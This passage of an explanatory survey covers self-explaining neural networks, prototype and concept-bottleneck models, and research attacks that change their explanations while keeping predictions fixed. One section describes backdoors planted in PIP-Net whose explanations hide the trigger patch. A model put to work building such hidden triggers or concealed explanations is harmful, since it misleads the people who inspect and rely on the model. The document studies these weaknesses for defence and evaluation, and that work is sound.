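| Thick 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Thin 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Thick 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Thin 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Both codes identify the kind of image exactly, so a decoder can reconstruct it equally well from either. But the first encoder activates two concepts per image, for a sparsity penalty of 2, and the second activates one, for a penalty of 1. Training with this penalty would therefore favour the second encoder, whose concepts overlap in meaning. Two of them contain thickness and two contain roundness, so a reader who wants to know whether thickness affected a prediction has to compare several concepts.

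Concepts can also overlap by being near-duplicates. The documentation of theanets, a software library for neural networks, warns that a sparsity penalty often leads a model to learn slightly different copies of the same feature. For example, a network might learn one concept for strokes slanting at 40 degrees and another for strokes at 50 degrees. It can then describe each image with a single active concept, but a person would probably see the same thing in both sets of examples. *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which extracts concepts with a sparse autoencoder and names them automatically, also notes that sparsity does not guarantee that the autoencoder's units match concepts people can interpret.

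Later designs try to limit the number of concepts and their overlap in other ways. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock et al., 2024) assigns each class five features on average and allows only positive, negative or neutral relationships between a feature and a class. This keeps the explanation short even if many features are active. *ProtoX-AD* (2026), a network that detects anomalies in time series, defines diversity as concepts holding non-overlapping information in latent space. It learns several prototypes per class to capture different variations. But points far apart in latent space can still decode to series that look alike to a person, so this definition does not guarantee that the concepts differ in meaning.

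### Choosing the strongest examples

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define a concept's top examples with a formula. If X is a sample of the data and l is the number of examples to show, the examples for concept i are

Xⁱ = argmax Σ h(x)ᵢ, with the sum over all x in X̂,

where X̂ ranges over every subset of X that contains exactly l inputs. In words, consider every possible group of l inputs, add up the activations of concept i in each group, and keep the group with the highest total. Since each input adds its own activation regardless of the others, the answer is always the l inputs with the highest activations.

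Suppose that five images have these activations on one concept:

| Image | Appearance | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A 7 slanting strongly to the right | 0.9 |
| B | A 7 slanting to the right | 0.8 |
| C | An upright 1 | 0.1 |
| D | A 4 slanting to the left | −0.7 |
| E | A 9 slanting strongly to the left | −0.9 |

With l = 2, there are ten possible pairs. The explanation shows A and B because they have the highest total, 1.7. A and C are next with 1.0, and D and E have the lowest total, −1.6.

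Someone who sees only those two pictures could reasonably conclude that the concept detects 7s, or strokes slanting to the right. The full table suggests that it measures slant in both directions. An activation of −0.9 means a strong slant to the left, but the viewer would probably take it to mean that there is no right-slanting stroke. The third example, C, is almost neutral, and the first left-slanting image appears only at l = 4.

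This affects the prediction because a SENN multiplies the activation by its relevance score. As the students point out, a positive score then produces a negative contribution when the activation is negative. With a score of 2, the concept adds 1.8 to the output for image A and subtracts 1.8 from the output for image E. The viewer sees a positive score next to two right-slanting 7s, but doesn't see the left slant that lowered the output for E. Also showing the l inputs with the *lowest* activations would fix this example with little extra effort. The students later objected that showing only the highest is arbitrary.

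The lower end is less of a problem for many sparse autoencoders. The one for pathology slides sets negative activations to zero, so a low value just means the concept is inactive.

The formula also doesn't account for variety. A and B are both 7s, and a third 7 with an activation of 0.85 would have displaced B. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), which studies concepts in visual processing, has an optional step that makes the examples *more* alike. This step compares highly activated candidates using CLIP, groups similar ones, and selects 20 images that share a visual concept. The resulting set is easier to name, but it can hide part of what the concept does. If a concept responds equally to zebras and striped shirts, keeping only the zebras gives an explanation that wrongly excludes the shirts. Similarity among the examples is therefore weaker evidence of a coherent concept when the set has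 been filtered this way.

Some researchers select a unit's examples by a criterion other than activation. *FACE* describes Relevance Maximization, which selects the training examples in which the unit is most relevant to the network's output. These can differ from the examples that activate it most strongly. For instance, a unit may respond strongly to a blue sky without affecting the prediction, while its weaker response to a blue ship decides the class.

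Even so, collecting the inputs that activate a unit is still the most common approach, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026). A sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 units, too many for people to examine, so developers give the collected texts or images to a language model and ask what they have in common. *Concepts from Representations* does this with the top images for each concept, then has a language model score the descriptions and discards those that are hard to see, unhelpful for classification, or about shortcuts such as the background. This solves the problem of scale, but the language model gets the same one-sided evidence as a person would. Given only A and B, it might also answer "the digit 7". Discarding descriptions of backgrounds also makes the list of concepts look better, though the original network may still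 use backgrounds.

### Two alternatives they did not test

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested two other ways to ground a concept. One is the generated prototype already mentioned, an input that maximises one concept's activation minus the sum of the others'. The subtraction is meant to keep the other concepts inactive, but if activations can be negative, it favours inputs that push the others below zero. Suppose there are three concepts, and one synthetic image gives activations of 0.8, 0 and 0. It activates only the first concept and scores 0.8. Another image gives 0.6, −0.5 and −0.5. It scores 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.6, even though it activates the first concept less and the other two are far from zero. Subtracting the *absolute* values of the other activations would give the first image 0.8 and the second −0.4, which is closer to the stated aim.

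The other suggestion is to inspect the encoder's learned filters. A filter in the first convolutional layer is a small grid of weights for neighbouring pixels. If the large positive weights lie along a diagonal, with negative weights on either side, a person can see from the grid that the filter responds to diagonal strokes. Unlike top examples, the grid shows what the filter computes for any image.

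It is difficult to work out what a concept means from the encoder's filters. In the MNIST encoder, the second layer's filters work on the first layer's outputs instead of on pixels, so their weights are much harder to picture. The final layer then computes each concept by combining the outputs of many filters at many positions. A diagonal filter may contribute to every concept, positively in one place and negatively in another. Inspecting that filter would show us a feature the encoder can use, but not what concept 3 means.

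### Reading the concepts from digits and photographs

For the MNIST illustration, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used so few concepts that each digit couldn't have its own, and the network had to group digits by shared features. They displayed each concept as a grid of top examples. They thought Concept 3 seemed to represent diagonal strokes, mostly in 7s, and it counted strongly in favour of the prediction for both digits they explained. Concept 4 consisted largely of stylised 2s, and it was relevant to the second prediction but counted against the first.

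These readings are plausible, but others fit the pictures too. When the students went through the explanation of a 9, they described concept 3 as a horizontal dash *together with* a diagonal stroke, and remarked that such explanations require some imagination. A 7 has both strokes, so a grid of 7s cannot show whether the concept depends on one of them, both, or the whole digit. To find out, one could erase the dash from several 7s and see whether the activation falls, or test the concept on slanted 1s, which have a diagonal but often no dash.

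The reading of concept 4 combines "diagonal stroke", a part that different digits can share, with "stylised 2", which is close to being a class. If concept 4 mainly detects 2s, saying that an image is a 2 because concept 4 is active explains little about how the network recognised it.

Another NeurIPS reviewer called MNIST a simple data set and asked for evidence that the network can learn higher-order concepts on other data sets, such as CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The paper's appendix illustrates concepts learned from CIFAR-10, which had clear dominant colours and patterns. Concept 5, for example, showed stripes and vertical lines. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not describe any concept as an object part, such as a wing or a wheel.

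Colours and stripes are easier to interpret than single pixels, but they are far from the features people would give as reasons for calling something a deer. Reconstruction may be partly responsible. In a small photograph, sky or grass can cover many pixels, so a code with few numbers can reduce the squared error a lot by recording the main colours. Recording an animal's legs would reduce it less because they cover far fewer pixels.

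The concepts did suggest why the network classified one picture of a deer as a ship. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded from the explanation that the blue background had caused the mistake by counting against "deer". This hypothesis is sensible, and a map of important pixels might have highlighted the background without suggesting that its colour was the problem. But it depends on interpreting a concept as "blue" from its top examples, which could equally be read as pictures of water or sky. Recolouring the background green without changing the deer would show whether the colour caused the mistake.

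## How the concepts produce a prediction, and the first results (2018)

SENN turns concept activations into a prediction with a formula like linear regression, except that the weights change with each input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola build the formula in stages, starting from a model that most people can understand.

### From fixed weights to changing ones

A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

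f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

Suppose a model scores a patient's risk as 0.1 × age + 0.02 × blood pressure + 0.5. A 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 gets 5 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 7.9. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why such a model is easy to interpret. The inputs are measured quantities, the sign and size of each term show how that input affected the score, and the terms are added, so the effects of different inputs stay separate.

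The drawback of fixed coefficients is that ten extra points of blood pressure have the same effect at age 30 as at age 80. The first change is therefore to let a neural network compute the coefficients from the input, which gives f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx. This formula multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds up the products. Blood pressure could then have a coefficient of 0.02 for one patient and 0.05 for another.

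This makes the model far more flexible, but the coefficients can lose their meaning. For example, f(x) = x³ fits the new form with θ(x) = x². At x = 2, the output is 8 and the coefficient is 4. In a linear regression, a coefficient of 4 would mean that raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.4. Here it raises the output by about 1.26, because the coefficient grows too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore want θ(x) to change slowly, so that the model behaves like a linear one around each input.

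The next change is to replace the raw inputs with concepts:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here h(x) contains the concept activations and θ(x) contains the relevance scores. A classifier has a separate relevance score for each pair of concept and class, so a digit classifier with five concepts computes 50 scores. The explanation normally shows the five scores for the predicted class.

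Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also allow other ways of combining the products, but used a plain sum in all their experiments. Later researchers have mostly kept it. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses the same sum and the same three-part loss.

### The definition

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call a model self-explaining if it combines the products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) with some function g and meets five conditions:

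1. The function g treats each product separately and adds up the results, so that no concept's effect depends on another's product.
2. Raising any one product never lowers the output.
3. Near any input, the relevance scores change by at most some constant L times the change in the concept activations.
4. Each concept is an interpretable representation of the input.
5. There are few concepts.

The explanation of a prediction is the full list of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). Linear models meet the definition, and so do nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign an input the class of its most similar stored examples.

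A plain sum automatically satisfies the first two conditions. The last two depend on the application, and the definition includes no test for either. For instance, it does not specify how many concepts count as few. The paper's MNIST illustration uses a handful, while a poster by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describes a network with 20 learned concepts.

The third condition is weak because L can be any number and can differ between inputs. If the concepts are the raw inputs, ordinary neural networks meet it. Even the x³ example meets it, although its coefficient is a third of the true slope. In practice, any stability comes from a penalty during training.

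### Reading the products

Suppose a network has two concepts, with activations h = (0.8, −0.5) and relevance scores θ = (2, 3) for some class:

| | Activation | Relevance score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Concept 2 | −0.5 | 3 | −1.5 |

The class's score is 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1. Concept 2 counts against the class because its activation is negative, and it nearly cancels concept 1. Someone who looked only at the relevance scores would wrongly conclude that both concepts supported the class and that concept 2 mattered more.

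A concept's contribution is the amount it added to this prediction, which is its relevance score multiplied by the concept's value. The score alone shows how much the output would change if the concept changed. As long as the scores stay the same, raising concept 2 by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.3.

Even the product depends on where a concept's zero lies, which may not have been a deliberate choice. Adding 1 to every activation of concept 2 and subtracting 3 from the total leaves the output for this input at 0.1, but changes concept 2's contribution from −1.5 to +1.5. Zero has an obvious meaning for a count of prior offences but usually not for a number in an autoencoder's code, so a negative contribution from a learned concept is harder to interpret than one from a measurement.

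The explanation also does not show why concept 2 had a relevance score of 3. One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that a neural network computes the relevance scores θ(x), so the design only moves the uninterpretable part somewhere else. The CIFAR-10 model gives this objection some support, because its concept encoder has two small convolutional layers, while its relevance network has five much wider ones and several further layers. The same reviewer added that slowly changing scores help only in a small region around one input, whereas people want to know how that input compares with the rest of the data.

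### What the stability penalty restrains

If the relevance scores were constants, the output would be a linear function of the concepts, and each score would be the slope of the output with respect to its concept. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to the input would then be θᵀJ_h. Here J_h is the Jacobian of h, a table of how fast each concept changes with each input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise the difference between this and the actual gradient:

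L_θ = ‖∇f − θᵀJ_h‖

They use this stand-in because making θ match the slopes directly is hard, while a computer can calculate every part of the formula.

The product rule shows what the penalty amounts to. Since f is the sum of the products θᵢhᵢ, its gradient has two parts, one from changes in the concepts and one from changes in the relevance scores:

∇f = θᵀJ_h + hᵀJ_θ

Subtracting θᵀJ_h leaves

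L_θ = ‖hᵀJ_θ‖

The x³ example confirms this. With h(x) = x and θ(x) = x², the slope of the output at x = 2 is 12 and the coefficient is 4, a difference of 8. The coefficient changes at a rate of 2x = 4, and multiplying that rate by h = 2 also gives 8.

*An Interpretable Neural Network for Parameter Inference* (Pfitzinger, 2021) states the matching result for independent raw inputs, which is that the coefficients equal the gradient of the output if they do not change with the input. *C-SENN* (2022) describes the penalty as making θ(x) robust to small changes in the concepts. The penalty was intended to do this, but its formula does not fully achieve it, for two reasons.

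Changes in different relevance scores can cancel. In the two-concept example, suppose a small change to the input leaves the activations at 0.8 and −0.5 but moves the relevance scores from (2, 3) to (2.5, 3.8). The weighted changes are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4, which add up to zero, so the change incurs no penalty. The contributions go from 1.6 and −1.5 to 2.0 and −1.9, and the output is still 0.1. A concept's relevance score can also change without penalty if its activation is zero.

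The other gap matters more for learned concepts. The penalty no longer contains J_h, so it does not directly limit how fast the concepts change with the input. Suppose the relevance scores stay fixed at (2, 3) and two almost identical images have activations of (0.8, −0.5) and (−0.7, 0.5). The contributions are 1.6 and −1.5 for the first image and −1.4 and 1.5 for the second. Both outputs are 0.1 and the penalty is zero, yet each concept's contribution has opposite signs in the two explanations. The reconstruction loss does not prevent this either, because a decoder can learn to turn two very different codes into similar pictures.

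*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) notes that SENN optimises stability only indirectly, and that its penalty requires a network with SENN's structure. Some later designs replaced the penalty with a more direct one. In *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021) predict several time series from their past values, which serve as the concepts. They penalise the squared change in the coefficients from each time step to the next. Squared changes cannot cancel each other out, so if the penalty reaches zero, the coefficients are constant and the model is linear. The concepts are raw inputs, so there is no encoder that could behave erratically.

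Pfitzinger instead pulls each input's coefficients towards the average coefficients of similar inputs. He argues that SENN's penalty gives biased coefficients when features depend on each other, because a gradient measures the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. In a table of defendants, for example, age and the number of prior offences tend to rise together.

Norrenbrock et al. avoid the problem by making the weights constant. J_θ is then zero everywhere, so there is nothing to penalise, and training no longer needs what they call a computationally expensive optimisation. The original penalty takes more computation for larger images. With 20 concepts, J_h has 15,680 entries for an MNIST digit but about three million for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. With constant weights, their network scored 74.3% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes,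 against 76.1% for the ordinary network. This suggests that accuracy doesn't depend on having weights that change with the input if the features are good enough, though their encoder is also much larger than the one from 2018.

### Accuracy

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted to show that a self-explaining network could match an ordinary one. They reported these accuracies:

| Data | Concepts | SENN | Comparison |
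|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no stability penalty | Learned | 99.11% | Slightly above typical results for LeNet, an early image network |
| MNIST, strongest penalty (λ = 1) | Learned | 98.7% | |
| COMPAS | Raw inputs | 82.02% | 78.54% for logistic regression |
| CIFAR-10 | Learned | 78.56% | Described as on par with regularised models of its size |

On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, the strongest penalty raises the number of errors from 89 to about 130. This is a small loss of accuracy, although *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* later reported a larger one as the penalty grew. The version of SENN used to illustrate the digit concepts scored 99.03%.

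The result without the penalty is weak evidence about the concepts. If every activation were fixed at 1, the output would just be the sum of the relevance scores, and the relevance network could classify the digits by itself. The result at λ = 1 is more informative because a strong penalty discourages this shortcut. With constant concepts, the penalty would equal the size of the output's whole gradient.

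On COMPAS, SENN was about 3.5 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression. Both models used the raw inputs, so the comparison shows that letting the coefficients vary helped, but it does not test learned concepts. The labels are the company's risk scores, so accuracy here measures agreement with the company's algorithm, not success at predicting new offences. Before training, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed some cases in which a defendant's label differed from that of at least 80% of otherwise identical defendants. They attribute the fairly low accuracy of both models to such inconsistencies.

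They also used several tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data, again with raw inputs as concepts. The paper describes the accuracy on these only as "competitive". A NeurIPS reviewer had complained about this wording in the submitted version, and about an MNIST error rate given only as below 3%. The published paper gives exact figures for MNIST but still none for the UCI tables.

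The remaining evidence on accuracy with learned concepts comes from CIFAR-10, but the paper does not report the accuracy of an ordinary network trained alongside SENN. Another reviewer had suggested that the reconstruction loss might limit accuracy, though the relevance network should not. Training SENN with and without that loss would have tested this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

### Testing the explanations

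Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola evaluated the explanations on explicitness (whether people can understand them immediately), faithfulness (whether the relevance scores reflect true importance) and stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations).

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged explicitness by eye, comparing SENN's explanations of digits with pixel maps from other methods. They did not ask anyone outside the project to interpret a concept or predict an output from it.

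To test faithfulness, they removed one concept at a time by setting its relevance score to zero and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They then calculated the correlation between these drops and the relevance scores. This is cleaner than removing pixels, because painting pixels black or replacing them with an average creates an image unlike any in the training data.

In the two-concept example, suppose that a logistic function turns the class's score of 0.1 into a probability of 52%. Removing concept 1 changes the score to −1.5 and lowers the probability to 18%, while removing concept 2 changes the score to 1.6 and raises the probability to 83%. Removing the concept with the lower relevance score therefore causes the larger drop, so the correlation between relevance scores and probability drops is −1. The contributions, 1.6 and −1.5, have a correlation of +1 with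 the drops. The measure can therefore give a low score to an explanation that is correct when each relevance score is multiplied by its concept's value.

The test is too easy if we use the products, because the network computes the class's score by adding them up, so removing a concept changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution. A good result therefore confirms only that the last step is a sum. Changing the concept in the image might have a different effect, since that could change the relevance scores too. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns more generally that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Its example is attention, a mechanism that weights the parts of an input. Researchers had treated attention as an explanation until later work cast doubt on that use.

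The faithfulness comparison also used raw inputs, taken from UCI tables. It included two post hoc methods: LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs around one input, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. The paper reports a separate result for learned concepts on MNIST but doesn't compare it with another method.

For stability, they searched near each input x for the x′ that gives the largest value of

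‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A low value means that the relevance scores change little relative to changes in the concepts, even in the worst case found. For methods that explain raw inputs, the ratio uses their explanations in place of θ and the inputs in place of h. For tabular data, where tiny artificial changes may be meaningless, x′ can be another example from the data.

SENN did much better than the other methods on this measure. For one image of a 7, the poster gives ratios of 0.01 for SENN, 6.23 for LIME, and between 0.91 and 1.66 for five others. In another demonstration, adding faint noise to a digit changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001 but visibly altered the post hoc explanations. For two COMPAS defendants who differed only in whether the data listed them as African American, SENN gave more consistent explanations when trained with the penalty than without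 it.

The competitors' true worst cases may be even worse than those found, because the search was limited to 40 tries per input for LIME and 200 for the others, while SENN's gradients allowed a direct search. But the MNIST ratios are in different units, because SENN's is divided by the change in concepts and the others' by the change in pixels. Multiplying all of SENN's concept activations by 10 and dividing its relevance scores by 10 would make its ratio 100 times smaller without changing any contribution or prediction. In the UCI comparison, the denominators match because SENN's concepts are the inputs themselves.

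The ratio also has the same gap as the penalty. If two almost identical images have activations of (0.8, −0.5) and (−0.7, 0.5) and the same relevance scores, the numerator is zero, so the pair counts as perfectly stable even though the contributions have changed sign. If the relevance scores differ slightly, a larger difference in activations makes the ratio smaller. An erratic concept encoder can therefore improve a network's stability result, and Zheng and colleagues targeted the encoder in 2019.

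## Small input changes that alter the explanation (from 2019)

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network fail, usually by predicting the wrong class. Zheng and colleagues instead looked for altered MNIST digits that kept their predicted class but got a different explanation. They attacked a SENN with 12 learned concepts and a copy of the 2017 prototype classifier with 15 prototypes.

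In both attacks, each pixel could change by at most 0.3, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Both attacks used projected gradient descent to find the changes. At each step, this method calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would help the attack, shifts the pixel slightly in that direction, and reduces any total change above 0.3 to 0.3.

### A 9 with the concepts of a 2

The attack on SENN starts from one image, such as a 9, and a target image of another class, such as a 2. It looks for an altered 9, called x*, that minimises

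‖h(x*) − h(target)‖ + λ × (classification loss for "9")

The first term pulls the concept activations of the 9 towards those of the 2. The second term penalises any loss of confidence in the class "9". In the paper's example, the altered image still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as one, but its concept activations were close to those of the 2.

Zheng and colleagues then ran the attack on the whole test set. For each image, they measured the distance between its activations and those of the most similar unaltered image of the same class. They compared this with the distance between the altered image and the closest of 100 random targets, counting only targets from other classes. The second distance was typically smaller. An altered 9 could therefore be closer in its concepts to some 2 than the original 9 was to any other 9 in the test set. This is a demanding comparison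 because the test set contains about a thousand images of each digit.

Zheng and colleagues were surprised that the relevance scores hardly changed, because they had expected them to change as if the image were a 2. But SENN's output depends only on the concepts and the relevance scores, so if two images have nearly the same concepts but different classes, the difference must come from the relevance scores. This suggests that the relevance network can recognise a 9 largely by itself, which the 2018 accuracy results had not ruled out. If so, the top examples illustrate the less important part of the model.

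### A 2 that comes nearest to a 0

The attack on the prototype network has no target image. It increases the average distance to the prototypes of the correct class and reduces the average distance to all the others, again with a penalty for changing the prediction. These are some of the distances for a 2 that the network classified as a 2 before and after the attack:

| Prototype | Original image | Altered image |
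|---|---|---|
| First 2 | 0.23 | 1.29 |
| Second 2 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| One of the 0s | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| The 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| The 4 | 2.21 | 1.19 |

The nearest prototype to the altered image of a 2 is a 0. A user who takes this explanation at face value would conclude that the network classified the image as a 2 because it resembles a 0.

However, 0.94 is not very close. The altered image's 15 distances range from 0.94 to 1.63, whereas the original's ranged from 0.23 to 2.34. The attack made the image about equally far from every prototype, so the explanation now gives almost no information, rather than specific wrong information. The predicted class can stay the same because the network multiplies all the distances by learned weights, and small differences can still decide the result.

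After the attack, four of the five digits for which the paper gives distances were nearest to a prototype of the wrong class. The fifth, a 7, was still nearest to a 7, at a distance of 0.95, but a 1 was almost as close at 1.06. Across the test set, nearly all the original images were closest to prototypes of their own class. After the attack, the distances to the correct class and to the nearest wrong class had almost the same distribution, so they no longer showed which class was correct.

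### Why the stability ratio misses this

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola described their stability ratio as a worst-case, adversarial notion of robustness, but it divides the change in the relevance scores by the change in the concepts. If both change by 0.1, the ratio is 1. If the relevance scores change by 0.1 and the concepts change by 2, the ratio is 0.05, which counts as twenty times more stable even though the user sees a very different explanation. A search for the highest ratio therefore steers away from the inputs that Zheng and colleagues found.

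The prototype network is the extreme case because its weights are the same for every input, so the numerator is always zero. In the attack on the 2, the 15 distances changed by about 2.44 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The ratio is 0 / 2.44 = 0, the best possible score.

Dividing by the change in h makes sense if the concepts are reliable, because relevance scores should be able to change when the concepts do. The definition of a self-explaining model requires concepts to be interpretable but does not require them to be stable. Zheng and colleagues proposed adding a limit on how fast h may change with the input. The corresponding measure for an image x and its altered version x′ would be ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, which would be high for the altered digits.

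Like the original ratio, this measure depends on the scale of the activations. Measuring the change in the contributions θᵢhᵢ relative to the change in the input would avoid that problem. It would also capture changes in a contribution's sign.

### Moving a bird's head to its stomach

ProtoPNet classifies a bird by comparing its parts with parts of training photographs. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this is an explanation only if parts that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa, and they tested both directions.

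In the first test, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then altered the photograph to lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. They changed only the relevant patches, and no pixel by more than 8/255. In their examples, the networks still classified the birds correctly, but the head prototype now matched the stomach, with a similarity score that was high even for a genuine match.

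The attack succeeded on 99.5% of 200 correctly classified photographs with one network (a ResNet-18) and on 93.0% with a larger one (a ResNet-34). It targeted each photograph's five best-matching prototypes and counted as a success if any one of them moved, so the rate for a single prototype may be lower.

The prototypes were unchanged, and each was still the code of a real part of a training image. Anchoring prototypes to real examples therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the encoder can give a stomach nearly the same code as a head.

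### Labelled concepts are vulnerable too

Perhaps encoders are easy to fool because nobody tells them what their concepts should mean. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, tested concept bottleneck models, which learn from concept labels. They designed three attacks that leave the prediction unchanged:

- Erasure removes a concept that the model had detected.
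- Introduction adds concepts that it had not detected.
- Confounding does both at once.

They used the bird photographs with 112 concepts, the knee x-rays with 10, and a version of MNIST with 12. Ten of the MNIST concepts indicate which digit it is, and the other two whether the printed digit has curved or straight lines. They took 500 random test images from each data set and left out those with a wrong prediction or poorly predicted concepts.

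Here are the shares of concepts that the erasure attack removed. (For the x-rays, whose concepts are continuous, a concept counted as removed if its value changed by more than 2.)

| Training | MNIST | Birds | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and output together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts first, then output | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| With the defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

When Sinha and colleagues switched off the part of the attack that targets concepts, it removed at most 4% of them, so arbitrary noise was not responsible for the attack's effect. On MNIST, the introduction attack added more concepts than the model had originally detected (114%). Labels evidently do not make an encoder robust. Sinha and colleagues suggest that concepts trained together with the output are more vulnerable because they are more likely to pick up spurious correlations with the prediction.

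*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) found that an attack on one attribute also reduced accuracy on others, because the network had learned to use correlations among attributes to infer some from others.

The defence is a form of adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked inputs labelled with the correct answers. An inner loop alters each training image to make its predicted concepts as wrong as possible. An outer loop then adjusts the network to predict the right concepts for both the altered image and the original. Only the concept encoder learns during the first half of training, and the whole model learns during the second.

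### Prototypes taken from cars

An attacker with access to the model can also replace its prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. After training it on 200 bird species, they replaced every prototype with the most similar patch code from a collection of car photographs and retrained the model. The best of three versions still classified 85.7% of the birds correctly, down from 87.2%. The other two fell from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 84.5% to 77.8%.

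In one resulting explanation, the network identifies a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembles a headlight (similarity 3.23 out of 4). Baniecki and Biecek conclude that the network only looks interpretable.

A narrower reading of the result is that the attack changed the pictures much more than the computation. The encoder still came from a network trained on birds, and the attack chose the car patches whose codes were closest to the original prototypes, so comparing an image with the headlight may be almost the same calculation as comparing it with the original eye. This is still a problem for the explanation, because the pictures are what people see, and the model's accuracy is a poor indicator of whether the pictures make sense.

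They also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network. A backdoor is a change made during training that makes a model switch its prediction when a trigger appears, here a small patch in a corner of the image. The models classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone x-rays as normal or abnormal. For one skin-lesion model, the trigger switched 91.0% of predictions, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 87.5%. They also trained the network to give similar explanations with and without the trigger, so in successful cases the highlighted areas did not include the patch.

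Inspecting the prototypes in advance might not reveal the backdoor, because the images used to illustrate them contain no triggers. The attacker must control training, so these attacks are a greater risk to someone who downloads a model from a stranger than to someone who trains their own.

Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottlenecks for secure applications, because labelled concepts rule out the car substitution and would make a backdoor easier to notice. They had not tested backdoors on such models. Sinha and colleagues' results show that concept bottlenecks have their own weaknesses, and *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) found that they were more robust than ordinary networks to attacks in latent space but less robust to attacks in concept space. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) also targets the concept layer, searching for the smallest change to the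 concepts that alters the prediction.

### Does this matter if nobody is attacking?

One reply is that these inputs are artificial. Researchers had long known that chosen noise can fool neural networks, and an attacker who can alter an image could simply change the prediction. Under an ordinary attack with the same bound of 8/255, Hoffmann and colleagues' standard ProtoPNets classified none of the birds correctly, so the explanations are no more fragile than the predictions.

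People want explanations partly to check predictions, so an explanation that fails under the same conditions as the prediction is of limited use. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, analyse when a changed explanation would do harm. If a bank correctly rejects a loan but gives the wrong reason, the applicant may fix the wrong problem. In medicine, the reason for a diagnosis may determine the treatment. They expect an expert to notice a wrong explanation unless the case is ambiguous, whereas a novice might accept almost anything. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to read the explanation, so an attacker would only care about the output. The analysis helps decide which attacks to worry about, but it involved no experiments with users.

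The second test by Hoffmann and colleagues is a better answer because it needs no attacker. They applied heavy JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species, as could happen when a data set combines several sources. Compression leaves artefacts that people barely notice but that a network can use as a clue to the species. A ResNet-18 version of ProtoPNet scored 80.2% on test images compressed in the same way but only 44.8% on the original test images.

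In the paper's examples, removing the compression sharply lowered the similarity to the best-matching prototype and changed which prototypes ranked highest. The explanations for the compressed images still pointed to plausible parts of birds, and users had no sign that compression mattered. Unlike the attack on the stomach, this error could happen by accident, for example in a hospital with two kinds of scanner.

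Newer comparisons also use ordinary disturbances. *OPAL* reports how reliably prototypes stay with the same labelled body part when the image contains random noise. ProtoPNet scored 56.7 out of 100, and PIP-Net scored highest. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) also found PIP-Net the most robust to simple image alterations, both in where its prototypes matched and in how strongly. This may be due to PIP-Net's training, which rewards it for giving similar codes to two altered versions of one image. But Baniecki and Biecek planted their backdoors in PIP-Net, so stability under ordinary noise does not protect a network against someone who interferes with its training.

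*ProtoQuant* (2026) notes that a slight change to an image can activate a different set of prototypes. On a benchmark for this problem, its predictions and prototype rankings were more stable than those of competing designs.

### How small the changes are

The 2019 attacks used a bound of 0.3, nearly ten times the one that Hoffmann and colleagues used and large enough to turn a black background pixel a visible dark grey. A person can still read the digit, so the prediction should stay the same, but grey smudges could legitimately change a concept that measures stroke thickness or background brightness. Zheng and colleagues did not report results for smaller bounds, so their attacks do not show how the networks respond to changes that nobody can see. The attack on ProtoPNet is stronger evidence on this point.

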